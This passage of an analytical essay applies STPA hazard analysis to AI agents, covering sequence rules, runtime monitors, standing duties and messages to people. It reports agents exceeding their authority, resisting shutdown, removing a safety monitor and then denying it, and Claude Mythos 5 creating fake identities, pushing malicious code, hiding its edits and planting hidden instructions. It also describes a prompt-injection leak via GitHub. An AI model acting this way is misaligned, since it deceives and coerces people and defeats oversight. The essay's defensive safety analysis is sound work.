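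Suppose an analyst had written one row for "read a repository" and one for "propose a change". Reading is harmless because the agent works for the owner, who may see all the files. Proposing a change to a public repository is also routine, but it can be unsafe if the agent has just read private files. The analyst would probably look for unsafe conditions in the state of GitHub, such as who can see the repository and whether someone must approve the change, but reading private files doesn't alter that state. It changes only the text in the model's context, which is part of the controller, not the controlled process.

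Checking each call's contents helps with some leaks. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This scan would probably have missed much of what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like an access token. The same pattern also appeared in another product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, researchers at Noma Security used an ordinary-looking public bug report to make it leak private repositories in July 2026.

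### Rules about sequences

The simplest repair is to put the earlier action into the context:

> The agent proposes a change to a public repository after it has read a private repository in the same session.

This unsafe control action has all the usual parts once the analyst links it to a hazard, such as outsiders seeing private files. It adds only one yes-or-no variable to the context table, for whether the agent has read a private repository.

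Software can enforce the matching constraint if someone writes it in a formal language. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In words, the rule is that once the agent has read a private repository, it must never publish to a public one. In symbols:

> G(*read_private* → G ¬*publish*)

G means "at this step and every later one", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Before each call, the software adds the proposed call to the record of the session and checks whether the rule still holds.

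Invariant Labs suggests a stricter version that limits the agent to one repository per session. This is easier to check because nobody has to label repositories as private, but it stops the agent from comparing two public projects.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested rules of this kind on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer and confirmed that the order belongs to that customer. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 percent. With enforcement, both reached 100 percent. Claude also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, 75.2 percent instead of 71.8, because the software steered it toward a permitted call instead of just refusing.

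Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to enforce. The lock needs one:

> G(*lock* → F *release*)

F means "at this step or some later one". While the agent is still running, the software can't detect a violation of this rule, because the agent might release the lock in its next call. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that refuses the agent's "done" call until the task is complete, including any obligations that must come first. That works only if the agent tries to finish. The rule also sets no deadline, so an agent that released the lock after three weeks would comply. For a database that customers need, the analyst has to add a time limit in seconds.

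The calendar agent's duty to email every attendee directly after an update is also a rule about order, while its privacy rule depends on where data came from. Tracking the origin of data would work for the GitHub case too, even after several steps of copying and summarising. Unlike the rule on order, tracking would still let the agent publish a bug fix after reading private files, provided the system has kept the fix separate from the private data.

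Both repairs depend on what the software can observe. A single shell command can read a private file and upload it, so the session's record shows one call and no sequence to check. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that tracks data across steps, notes that software that sees a proposed call may miss what other processes and remote services do afterwards. The software also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own system. That system's formal guarantees also assume that the agent makes one call at a time, but some agents run several in parallel.

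### How many sequences there are

If an analyst gave each sequence its own row, 10 tools would produce 100,000 rows (10⁵) for 5 steps and 10²⁰ rows for 20 steps, even if we ignore what the agent writes in each call.

One rule can replace thousands of rows. Suppose that one of the ten tools reads private files and another publishes. Of the 100,000 sequences, 9⁵ = 59,049 never read a private file, and another 5 × 9⁴ = 32,805 read one but never publish afterwards. The remaining 8,146 break the rule above. The analyst doesn't have to check each one, but someone still has to realise that reading and publishing are the two steps that matter.

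Checking tools one at a time won't reveal harm that comes from combining them. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) includes a proof that if a combination of agent skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but skills that are safe individually can still be unsafe together.

Pairs are still few enough for a program to check. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and found 651 that passed inspection individually. A program checked all 211,575 pairs of these skills and flagged 22 percent because together they had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. People then audited 200 of the flagged pairs, with help from two language models, and the results suggest that about 18 percent of all flagged pairs were real risks. By that estimate, most flags were false alarms, but thousands of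 pairs were risky. The same 651 skills form about 46 million groups of three.

### How often harmless steps add up to harm

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 cases from pairs of skills. One skill could only find things, such as a device on a network, and the other could change them. The researchers counted a case as harmful only if the agent changed the same thing it had found. This never happened with the first skill alone and happened in 1.4 percent of trials with the second alone. When agents had both skills and a neutrally worded task, the average rate across nine models was 33.6 percent, ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.

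The low rates for single skills are partly due to the design, since a skill that only reads can't change anything. The differences between models are more informative. Wang and Qian's team also found that models varied greatly in their compliance when asked outright for a harmful action, and that compliance was highest with no skills installed. Whether harm occurs therefore depends on the model as well as on what its combined tools allow it to do.

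In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues had a harmless-looking review skill endorse a program before the agent decided whether to install it. The average rate of harmful installations across five models rose from 1.1 to 83.9 percent. An analyst can describe this case without a rule about sequences. The UCA is that the agent installs a harmful program, and the false endorsement belongs among the loss scenarios because it explains why the agent thought the program was safe.

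Longer sequences are also hard for filters to catch. For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 tasks that split a harmful goal into steps meant to look acceptable one at a time. They ran the tasks in sandboxes, mostly with open models, and had another model judge the results. Agents built on Claude Code carried out the harm in 20 to 83 percent of tasks, depending on the model running the agent. Four safety filters that read only the instructions flagged less than 5 percent of the tasks after reading the first step, and the best flagged 27 percent after reading every step.

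Not all of those first steps were harmless, though. For one model that Feng and colleagues followed step by step, the judge rated 23 to 34 percent of runs harmful after the first step and 45 to 68 percent by the third, depending on the software around the model. The increase is better evidence about the effect of combining steps than the final rate is.

Harmful sequences don't require an attacker. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the models that completed at least 90 percent of their runs went beyond their authority in 43 to 61 percent of them. One agent that had to draft an email searched a manager's mailbox for useful background. The search was unauthorized by itself, so an analyst could catch it in a table with one row per action. The sequence still mattered, because earlier, permitted calls had returned details that made the search look like a natural next step. Violations were usually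 avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without any on 86 percent of the tasks the researchers analyzed.

Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models procedures to follow and checked several aspects of each run. All seven did worst on the overall order of their calls, passing between 11 and 69 percent of those checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15 percent but still gave the right answer 94 percent of the time, so a company that checked only its answers would have noticed few of these ordering errors.

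### Does STPA already cover combinations?

A defender of STPA can reply that none of this requires a new method. Leveson and Thomas explicitly allow the context of a UCA to include previous actions and the state of the controller. Rismani and colleagues list detecting hazards from an "accumulation of disparate issues" as one benefit of applying STPA to AI. On this view, analysts who missed the GitHub leak would have written their contexts too narrowly.

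This is largely right for the GitHub case. An analyst following Thomas's procedure would start from the hazard that outsiders can see private files, then ask which facts make publishing text lead to that hazard. One obvious fact is whether the text contains private data, and the analyst could identify it without considering any sequence of steps.

Many other combinations need no history, because the first step changes the controlled process. Suppose the maintenance agent moves an export of customer records into a shared folder that only authorised staff can read, and a week later gives a supplier access to that folder. The second step is unsafe "while the folder holds customer records". This is an ordinary context that anyone can check by looking in the folder. The order doesn't matter, since giving the supplier access before moving the records is just as bad.

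The reply is weaker when the earlier step is recorded only in the agent's context, or when nobody knows which earlier steps matter. An analyst can record such a history in STPA, but its four columns cover one command at a time and don't prompt the analyst to look for earlier steps. For an agent with a shell, "previous actions" also includes every program the agent has run, so the context to analyze becomes as open-ended as the action. The analyst has to reduce that history to a few facts that software outside the agent can record, such as whether the agent has opened any file that contains customer records.

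## Which failures to act count as unsafe for an agent with no fixed duties?

Leveson and Thomas give a single entry in the "not provided" column for an aircraft's autobrake: the autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.

Several earlier decisions lead to that entry. The hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if it slows down too little after landing, so the engineers require it to slow down at a set rate within a set number of seconds. They give part of this job to the brake computer. Its failure to brake is an omission only because it has this responsibility, which is why no analyst lists the same failure as unsafe for the computer that runs the cabin lights.

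Whether a failure to act is unsafe also depends on the crew's choice. If the pilots have decided to brake by hand and left the autobrake off, the autobrake should do nothing.

### Why an omission needs a baseline

A general-purpose agent leaves countless actions undone at every moment, so an omission should not count as unsafe just because the missing action would have prevented a hazard. Suppose a disk fails and the company loses customer records (M-1). An hour earlier, the maintenance agent could have copied the records to another server, warned an engineer about the age of the disk, or moved the database to a cloud service. Any of these would have saved the records, but it would be absurd to list all three omissions as unsafe control actions.

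The analyst therefore needs a baseline, a statement of what the agent should have done. STPA takes this baseline from the responsibilities that engineers assign to each controller. A pilot's or nurse's role supplies most of these responsibilities, but the maintenance agent has only the request an engineer has just typed, unless the company specifies more.

### Omissions that only cost work

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists two omissions for the coding agent, not writing code and not running necessary shell commands. Each is a failure to do something the agent's task requires. Usually the only result is that the work doesn't get done, as when an engineer asks for a new button on a web page and doesn't get one.

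In STPA, unfinished work can count as a loss. Leveson and Thomas allow hazards that lead to a failed mission or poor performance. Carlucci and colleagues include lost revenue among their losses, but none of their eight hazards describes unfinished work.

One of the hazards the paper links to both omissions is a task beyond the range the company has validated, yet one of the paper's own constraints requires the company to halt such a task or continue it under closer oversight. An agent that writes no code in this situation has done roughly what the constraint calls for. The loss scenarios don't make the danger any clearer. Only one of the 35 types explains why the agent might not run necessary commands, and it describes an agent that meets a restriction and finds a way around it, which is an action, not an omission.

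An analyst can repair such an entry by adding the state of the system. "The agent writes no code when an engineer has asked it to fix a flaw that attackers are already using" leads to a hazard if the company lists exposed data as a hazard. It is likewise unsafe for a maintenance agent to free no space when the disk is about to fill. If the analyst can't name a state like this, they should enter "no hazard", as for train doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop.

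The coding agent's table leaves out the more serious failures to act. It lists an agent that keeps writing code after a stop command, but not one that keeps running shell commands after it. It also has no row for telling the engineer anything, so it has no place for an agent that breaks something and doesn't report it.

### Three possible baselines

Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to compress old logs. One of the logs shows that the last six hourly backups of the customer database failed. The agent compresses the logs, replies that it has finished, and doesn't mention the backups. Whether this counts as an omission depends on the baseline.

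If the baseline is the task, the agent has omitted nothing, because the engineer asked for compressed logs and got them. The request is written down, so people can usually agree on what it included. But this baseline covers only what the engineer thought to ask for. It also changes with every request, so an analyst can't write the entries in advance.

The company could instead attach a few standing duties to every task, such as a duty to report any threat the agent finds to customer records. The agent's silence about the backups then clearly counts as an omission. An analyst can write these entries once, before anyone knows what the tasks will be, but the list will cover only the duties somebody thought of.

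A third baseline is what a competent person in the same role would do. A good administrator would have told someone about the backups, whether or not a rule required it. This baseline covers situations nobody foresaw, but it is hard to apply. Two good administrators might disagree about whether to restart the backup program as well, and no software can check whether an agent acted competently. Comparing the agent with a person can also set the standard too low or too high. The agent can read a year of logs in a few minutes, so we might expect it to notice more than an administrator would. But it lacks what an administrator learns from talking to coworkers, such as the fact that the accountant keeps files in `/data/old`.

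Standing duties seem the best basis for the table, because an analyst can give each one a context and a hazard. The competent administrator is more useful for finding new duties. The company could ask such an administrator to read a sample of the agent's sessions and note every point where they would have spoken up or stopped. If the same note keeps appearing, the duty it describes belongs on the list.

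### Duties that developers already state

AI developers have published some standing duties for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

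*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section of the spec on oversight. The model must actively support people who try to correct it or shut it down, and it must keep its actions easy to follow. It should also flag any evidence of misalignment or weakened oversight, and say so when it disagrees with a decision. These duties to act apply whatever the task is.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, contains several duties specific enough for an analyst to adapt:

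- The model and the user agree on the scope of the work, which must include a time limit. When the time is up, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.
- If the model can't finish within the scope, it tells the user and asks for approval to go further.
- Any agents it has delegated work to must also obey a request to stop.
- Before an irreversible step, it tries to limit the damage in case the plan fails or someone shuts it down halfway. It might back up the current state, do a trial run, or write down what it has done and how to undo it.

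The last of these comes from a section on side effects. Mowshowitz reports that nobody could override that section until OpenAI's 2026 revision, which lets users do so. An engineer who tells the agent to stop asking questions and proceed may therefore switch off the protection against irreversible mistakes. A company that depends on this duty should enforce it outside the agent.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and less on rules, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. An agent could meet that priority by doing nothing, so an analyst can't use it alone to identify unsafe omissions.

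### Five standing duties for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent's list could start with five duties. Each row gives one example of an unsafe control action and the condition that makes the omission dangerous.

| Standing duty | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Stop when told | The agent does not stop deleting files when the engineer cancels the deletion (M-1). |
| Ask before irreversible steps | The agent does not ask the engineer before it deletes customer records that have no intact copy elsewhere (M-1). |
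| Report errors and damage | The agent does not tell the engineer that it has deleted customer records, while an old backup still holds them (M-1). |
| Hand over unfinished work | The agent does not tell the engineer, when its session ends, that it has moved only half of the database files (M-2). |
| Correct earlier false statements | The agent does not withdraw its statement that a backup succeeded, when the backup failed and the engineer is about to delete the originals (M-1). |

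None of these entries refers to what the agent knows. An agent that deletes customer records without noticing has still failed to report the deletion. The analyst examines the agent's ignorance as a cause in the fourth step. A possible safeguard is a program that counts the customer records after every cleanup and sends the result to the agent.

The contexts also show how soon the agent has to act. If the company keeps old backups for 30 days, a report of deleted records is useless on day 31. When the agent has emailed records to the wrong address (M-3), its report has to arrive within minutes to do any good, because the recipient may open the message at any time.

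"Stop" needs a definition as well. Carlucci and colleagues describe a shutdown that works only if the program cooperates, so an unresponsive program can delay it indefinitely. In another of their scenarios, the agent stops but leaves shared resources locked. For the maintenance agent, stopping should include releasing its locks and cancelling any scripts it has scheduled.

### Do agents keep these duties?

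Telling an agent to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. Palisade Research gave models a task and told them to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests. Clearer instructions made this less common, though OpenAI's reasoning models often continued to disable the shutdown script. Codex-mini dates from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. Cao and colleagues found that more recent models also carry on for too long when no shutdown is involved.

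Agents have also failed to report what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The agent broke two of the duties in the table, to report damage and to correct a false statement. This single incident doesn't show how often such things happen. But OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so a company can't treat a published duty as a safeguard.

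An agent can fail to report something without denying it. Before Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted his course platform, it replaced the current Terraform state file with an old one, and Grigorev did not notice. If the agent had sent a prominent message about the replacement before proposing to delete everything listed in the file, the database might have been saved.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

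If agents don't reliably keep their duties, the company can try to enforce them with software. But the simplest kind, a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it, can enforce prohibitions but can't make something eventually happen, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

The argument starts from the fact that the monitor can detect only what the program has done so far. To enforce a rule, the monitor must halt the program at a definite point, so every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Prohibitions meet this condition. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, much like the earlier rule against publishing after reading a private repository. Once the program has read a file, it breaks the rule as soon as it tries to send a message, whatever it might do later.

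The rule "the agent eventually reports any damage" fails the test for the same reason as the rule about eventually releasing a lock: the agent could always report the damage in its next step. Halting the agent as a precaution makes things worse, because a halted agent will never report anything.

Schneider also points out that a monitor of this kind never breaks its rule by forbidding too much, even if it forbids everything. An agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition, so no list of prohibitions can replace the "not provided" column.

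Two of the five duties are really prohibitions. "Ask before irreversible steps" means that the agent must not take such a step without an answer, so a monitor can block the deletion until the engineer approves it. "Stop when told" means that the agent must not act after the stop command, except to take a few cleanup steps, and a monitor can enforce that by halting the agent. This works even if the agent resists, as long as it can't access the monitor. The other three duties require the agent to say something, and a monitor can't make it do that by halting it.

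### Deadlines and monitors that act

A deadline helps with part of the problem. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, a monitor can't catch a program breaking the rule "Nobody has to wait forever". It can catch one breaking the rule "Nobody has to wait longer than a set maximum", because nothing that happens later can undo a wait that was too long.

The earlier rule for the maintenance agent's lock on the customer table set no deadline. With a limit of 30 seconds, it becomes

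> G(*lock* → F≤30 *release*),

where F≤30 means "within the next 30 seconds". The monitor now knows exactly when the agent has broken the rule.

But a monitor can detect a missed deadline without being able to prevent it. If it halts the agent when the 30 seconds are up, the lock may still be in place, and customers still can't reach the database. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of time, since it can't stop the clock at 29 seconds until the agent releases the lock.

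A monitor can do better if it can also act. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can suppress one of a program's actions without ending the program, or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could release the lock itself after 25 seconds. If the calendar agent stopped after changing a meeting, a monitor would likewise need to be able to insert actions to send the emails required by the agent's mustlist.

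Inserting an action works well when a program can carry out the duty without understanding it. Releasing a lock or cancelling an access token takes one fixed command. A monitor can also use the server's records to send the engineer a list of every file the agent deleted. That covers much of the duty to report damage and doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. But the list wouldn't show that one folder held the only copy of last year's invoices, and a monitor that inserts fixed commands can't detect that something the agent said earlier was false. For duties like these, the company can set a deadline and have the monitor call a person when the deadline passes. This still requires a trigger the monitor can detect, such as an unusually large deletion.

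A monitor that acts is also a controller, so it needs its own rows in the UCA table. Releasing a lock is unsafe while the agent is halfway through changing the database table, unless the database undoes the unfinished change first. Sending the list of deleted files is unsafe if the file names contain customers' names and the list goes to someone not authorised to see them (M-3).

### When a duty to act does harm

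Each duty to act gives the agent another reason to step in when nobody wants it to. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and in one of them the agent comes across a real danger that nobody else has noticed. If the agent recognises 90 percent of real dangers and wrongly sees a danger in 2 percent of the other sessions, it will raise about 20 false alarms a day and an average of 0.9 correct alarms.

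If the duty is only to tell someone, the agent will send 20 unnecessary messages a day. That is tolerable, although the person reading them may start to skim. If the duty is to fix the problem, then 20 times a day the agent will stop a healthy program, lock out a legitimate user or overwrite good data with an old copy.

Carlucci and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the people who oversee the coding agent. Their table lists both failing to kill a dangerous instance and killing one that is working normally. In one of their loss scenarios, a false alarm damages trust between the controllers, so people are slower to give or obey the next command, even when it is justified. In another, an earlier accident makes a controller overreact, which creates a new kind of error.

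OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibits unrequested intervention. A model may help a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It must stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. It also must not enforce law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing. OpenAI gives that job to a different controller. Automated monitoring checks for violations of its usage policies, and people review the results and may refer the most serious threats to the police. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version treats bad decisions similarly, in that the model should warn the user about what they may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them.

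This division also suits the maintenance agent, because the duties to stop, ask and report rarely do much damage when the agent is wrong about the danger. Stopping can still cause harm, though. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict, which would be a bad rule for an agent whose disk is about to fill, because doing nothing leads directly to M-2.

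Where a warning would come too late, the company can authorise a specific action in advance. It might allow the agent to move old logs to another disk when less than 2 percent of the space is left and no engineer has replied within ten minutes. It could also allow the agent to restart the backup program when backups fail. Restarting then becomes a command with its own row in the table, and the analyst has to fill in the "provided" column too. For example, a restart is unsafe if the program begins by deleting the oldest copy and that copy is the only good one left.

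## When is a message to a person a control action, and how can its content be analysed?

Four of the maintenance agent's five standing duties are forms of communication with an engineer: asking, reporting, handing over and correcting. The table treats each of these messages as a control action. Leveson and Thomas would probably classify most of them as feedback, because the engineer is in charge of the agent.

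### Control, feedback and influence

In the handbook, a controller issues a control action on purpose, to achieve a goal, and usually supervises and has authority over whatever it commands. A message that changes what its recipient does can still be feedback. For example, a high temperature reading is feedback even if it makes a controller turn on a fan. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to respond, but the declaration is also feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control. Controllers that don't command each other can also exchange "other information", which analysts draw as a horizontal arrow.

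By this test, the same sentence can fall into different categories. If an assistant tells its user to restart a server, the user is free to ignore it, so the advice is feedback or other information. If the assistant says the same thing to a second agent that it supervises, it is issuing a command. An organisation can also change a message's category by changing its own rules. For example, a hospital might first let nurses ignore an agent's advice on doses, then later require them to record a reason whenever they depart from it. The new requirement gives the agent some authority over the nurses.

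Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes of this kind usually don't matter much. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, they won't consider in the third step what happens when it is missing or late. But they will find the same scenarios in the fourth step, when they look for missing and late feedback.

This is convincing for a warning that never arrives. If an engineer deletes the original files after a backup has failed, an analyst looking for causes will soon ask whether anyone told the engineer about the failure. It also works for many false messages, since the fourth step covers incorrect feedback. That step even covers correct but misleading signals, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving.

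The reply is weaker when an agent sends a message to change what someone does. The fourth step works backward from the recipient's unsafe control actions, so analysts can find the message this way only if the recipient is in the control structure. An agent with email or web access can write to people the analysts did not include.

The handbook also attributes bad feedback mostly to faults, such as a broken sensor or a delay, rather than to a sender who chooses it for its effect. Leveson and Thomas do consider an adversary who forges feedback, but only as an addition for analysts who include security, and an analyst would not normally treat the company's own agent as that adversary.

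Some messages also change a decision without changing what the reader believes about the facts. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. An analyst who asked what the maintainer might wrongly believe about the code would miss this, because the attack put pressure on him by targeting his reputation.

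The label also affects who has to fix the problem. If the analyst treats bad advice as faulty feedback, the natural safeguard is to require the nurse to double-check it, whereas if the advice is a control action, the analyst inverts the entry into a constraint on the agent. It therefore seems best to give a row to every message the agent sends to get somebody to act, whichever way its arrow points in the control structure diagram. Some scenarios will then appear twice, but this does no harm.

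### Four ways to group messages

A single row for "send a message" would cover warning a nurse, lying to one, giving an order and offering reassurance. A row for "run a shell command" has the same problem, but a sandbox doesn't solve it for messages, because a message takes effect only later, when someone reads it. When the agent sends them, a lie and a warning look the same, since both are just text with an address.

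The analyst therefore has to group messages by something other than their observed effect. Here are four options:

| Grouped by | Example classes | What someone can check before sending | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the message does | Inform, ask, instruct, promise | The form of the sentence | A statement that works as an order |
| Recipient | Ward nurses, patients, outsiders | The address | Bad advice to a permitted reader |
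| The decision it feeds | Which dose to give, whether to accept a code change | Whether the decision is on the list | Decisions that nobody foresaw |
| Truth and completeness | True, false, misleading by omission | Claims that a record can confirm | Pressure that makes no factual claim |

Grouping messages by what they do helps the analyst think of different dangers. Information can be false, an instruction can be wrong for the patient, and a question can trick someone into revealing a password. A promise can cause harm after it is sent. If an agent writes "I will watch this patient's readings overnight" but its session ends at midnight, nobody will be watching after that. However, the form of a message is a poor guide to what it does. A busy nurse may well treat the statement "Children of this weight usually get 4 mg" as an instruction.

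Grouping messages by recipient is the easiest grouping to enforce because software can check a recipient without understanding the text. It works poorly for public posts, such as the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, a post addressed to everyone that targeted one person.

An analyst can check whether a message is true when there is a record to compare it with, such as a record of a patient's weight. Completeness is harder to check because every message leaves out most facts. The analyst can test for it only by knowing what the reader is deciding. An omission then matters if the missing fact would change that decision.

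For STPA, the most useful starting point is the reader's decision. It usually leads to a control action by the reader, such as giving a drug or accepting a code change. The analyst can fill in the row for that action first, then use the contexts that make it unsafe to identify contexts in which the message could be unsafe.

### An agent that advises a nurse

Suppose an agent answers nurses' questions about doses on a children's ward. A 20 kg child needs morphine, and the ward's guideline allows 0.1 mg per kg, so the dose is 2 mg. The ward stocks morphine solutions of 1 mg per mL and 10 mg per mL, so the nurse must inject 2 mL of the weaker solution or 0.2 mL of the stronger one.

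The hazard, N-1, is that a patient receives more of a drug than is safe for them. The nurse's control action is to give a dose, and it can be unsafe because the amount is too large, because it comes too soon after the previous dose, or because it goes to the wrong patient. The analyst can use these conditions to write entries for the agent:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Provided | The agent tells the nurse to inject 2 mL when the nurse has taken the 10 mg/mL solution from the cabinet (N-1). |
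| Not provided | The agent does not tell the nurse about an earlier dose when the emergency department gave the child morphine half an hour ago and the ward's chart does not show it (N-1). |
| Too late | The agent corrects the child's weight from 20 kg to 12 kg after the nurse has given the dose (N-1). |

The first entry describes a tenfold overdose, 20 mg instead of 2 mg, which can happen even if the agent's message contains no error. "Inject 2 mL" is correct for the weaker solution but causes the overdose if the reader is holding the stronger one. A program that compared the message with the guideline and the child's weight would approve it.

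The nurse may act on a message for hours after the agent sends it. If the agent advises 2 mg every four hours and the child's kidneys later begin to fail, the advice stays on the screen until someone removes it. The list therefore needs a second command, "withdraw advice", with its own row.

The handbook's rule against writing the controller's beliefs into the context applies here only to the agent, which is the controller. The nurse's beliefs are part of the situation the agent is trying to affect, so an entry may mention them, as in "when the nurse thinks the solution is the weaker one". But nobody can check a belief directly, so it is better to name something observable that stands in for it, such as which solution the cabinet dispensed or which chart the nurse has open.

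The reader's experience also matters. A nurse who has worked with children for years would probably notice that 20 mg is far too much and stop, but a nurse on a first shift in the ward might not. The analyst therefore has to state who the agent is for, such as qualified nurses on this ward, and the hospital then has to make sure nobody else relies on it. Although STPA is a worst-case method, assuming the worst possible reader would make every message unsafe, because such a reader could misunderstand anything.

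### What readers do with good advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, later published in Nature Medicine) measured how much information is lost between a model and its reader. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

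When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent, on average. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

The conversations suggest that both the people and the model contributed. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

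The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were members of the public acting out a scenario, so the percentages are weak evidence about nurses. But the gap of 60 percentage points is a strong reason not to judge an agent's messages by testing the agent alone. The hospital should test agents and nurses in pairs, and count the doses that the nurses would give.

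Readers can also follow advice too readily. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The researchers also checked 466,769 claims and found that where these methods made the models more persuasive, they tended to make the claims less accurate.

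These participants reported opinions, and changing a stated political opinion is quite different from changing a dose. The result still matters for a hospital's agent, because developers who reward the agent when nurses accept its advice may make it more convincing but also wrong more often. It also means that an analyst can't treat a message's persuasiveness as evidence that it was true.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

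The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, documented an agent that used messages to get around a person's refusal. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".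 The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Checking whether each message was true would have caught only some of this. A complaint about fairness makes no claim that anyone could check, and a comment from a fake account might say nothing false about the code. The comment would still mislead the maintainer about who sent it, because the maintainer would take several accounts for several people. An analyst can include this deception in an entry: "The agent posts support for its own code change under another name while a maintainer is deciding whether to accept the change."

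Before the incident, an analyst would have had little reason to write that entry. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. This meant the agent could also message people, even though nobody had given it a messaging tool. AISI had not expected agents to use the internet this way. It also had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such an instruction.

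Some of the messages were for other programs. The model planted hidden instructions where it expected AI coding assistants to read them, and one agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left. None of these messages had authority under the handbook's test. But a program that obeys whatever it reads treats information as a command, so an analyst should not rely on formal authority to decide which messages to a program need a row.

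Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very hard to solve within the rules. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went outside the exercise's scope in some runs with correct instructions.

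An agent may send a message it shouldn't, even if it can recognise the problem when asked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested something close to this in a simulation. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

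So the model could often answer the question correctly but didn't act on the answer. Software that runs this check separately and blocks the message based on the result could do better than trusting the agent in the middle of its task, but that depends on the evidence the software provides. Without the added information, Mythos 5 often labelled the maintainer as simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too.

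### Templates, approval and limits on recipients

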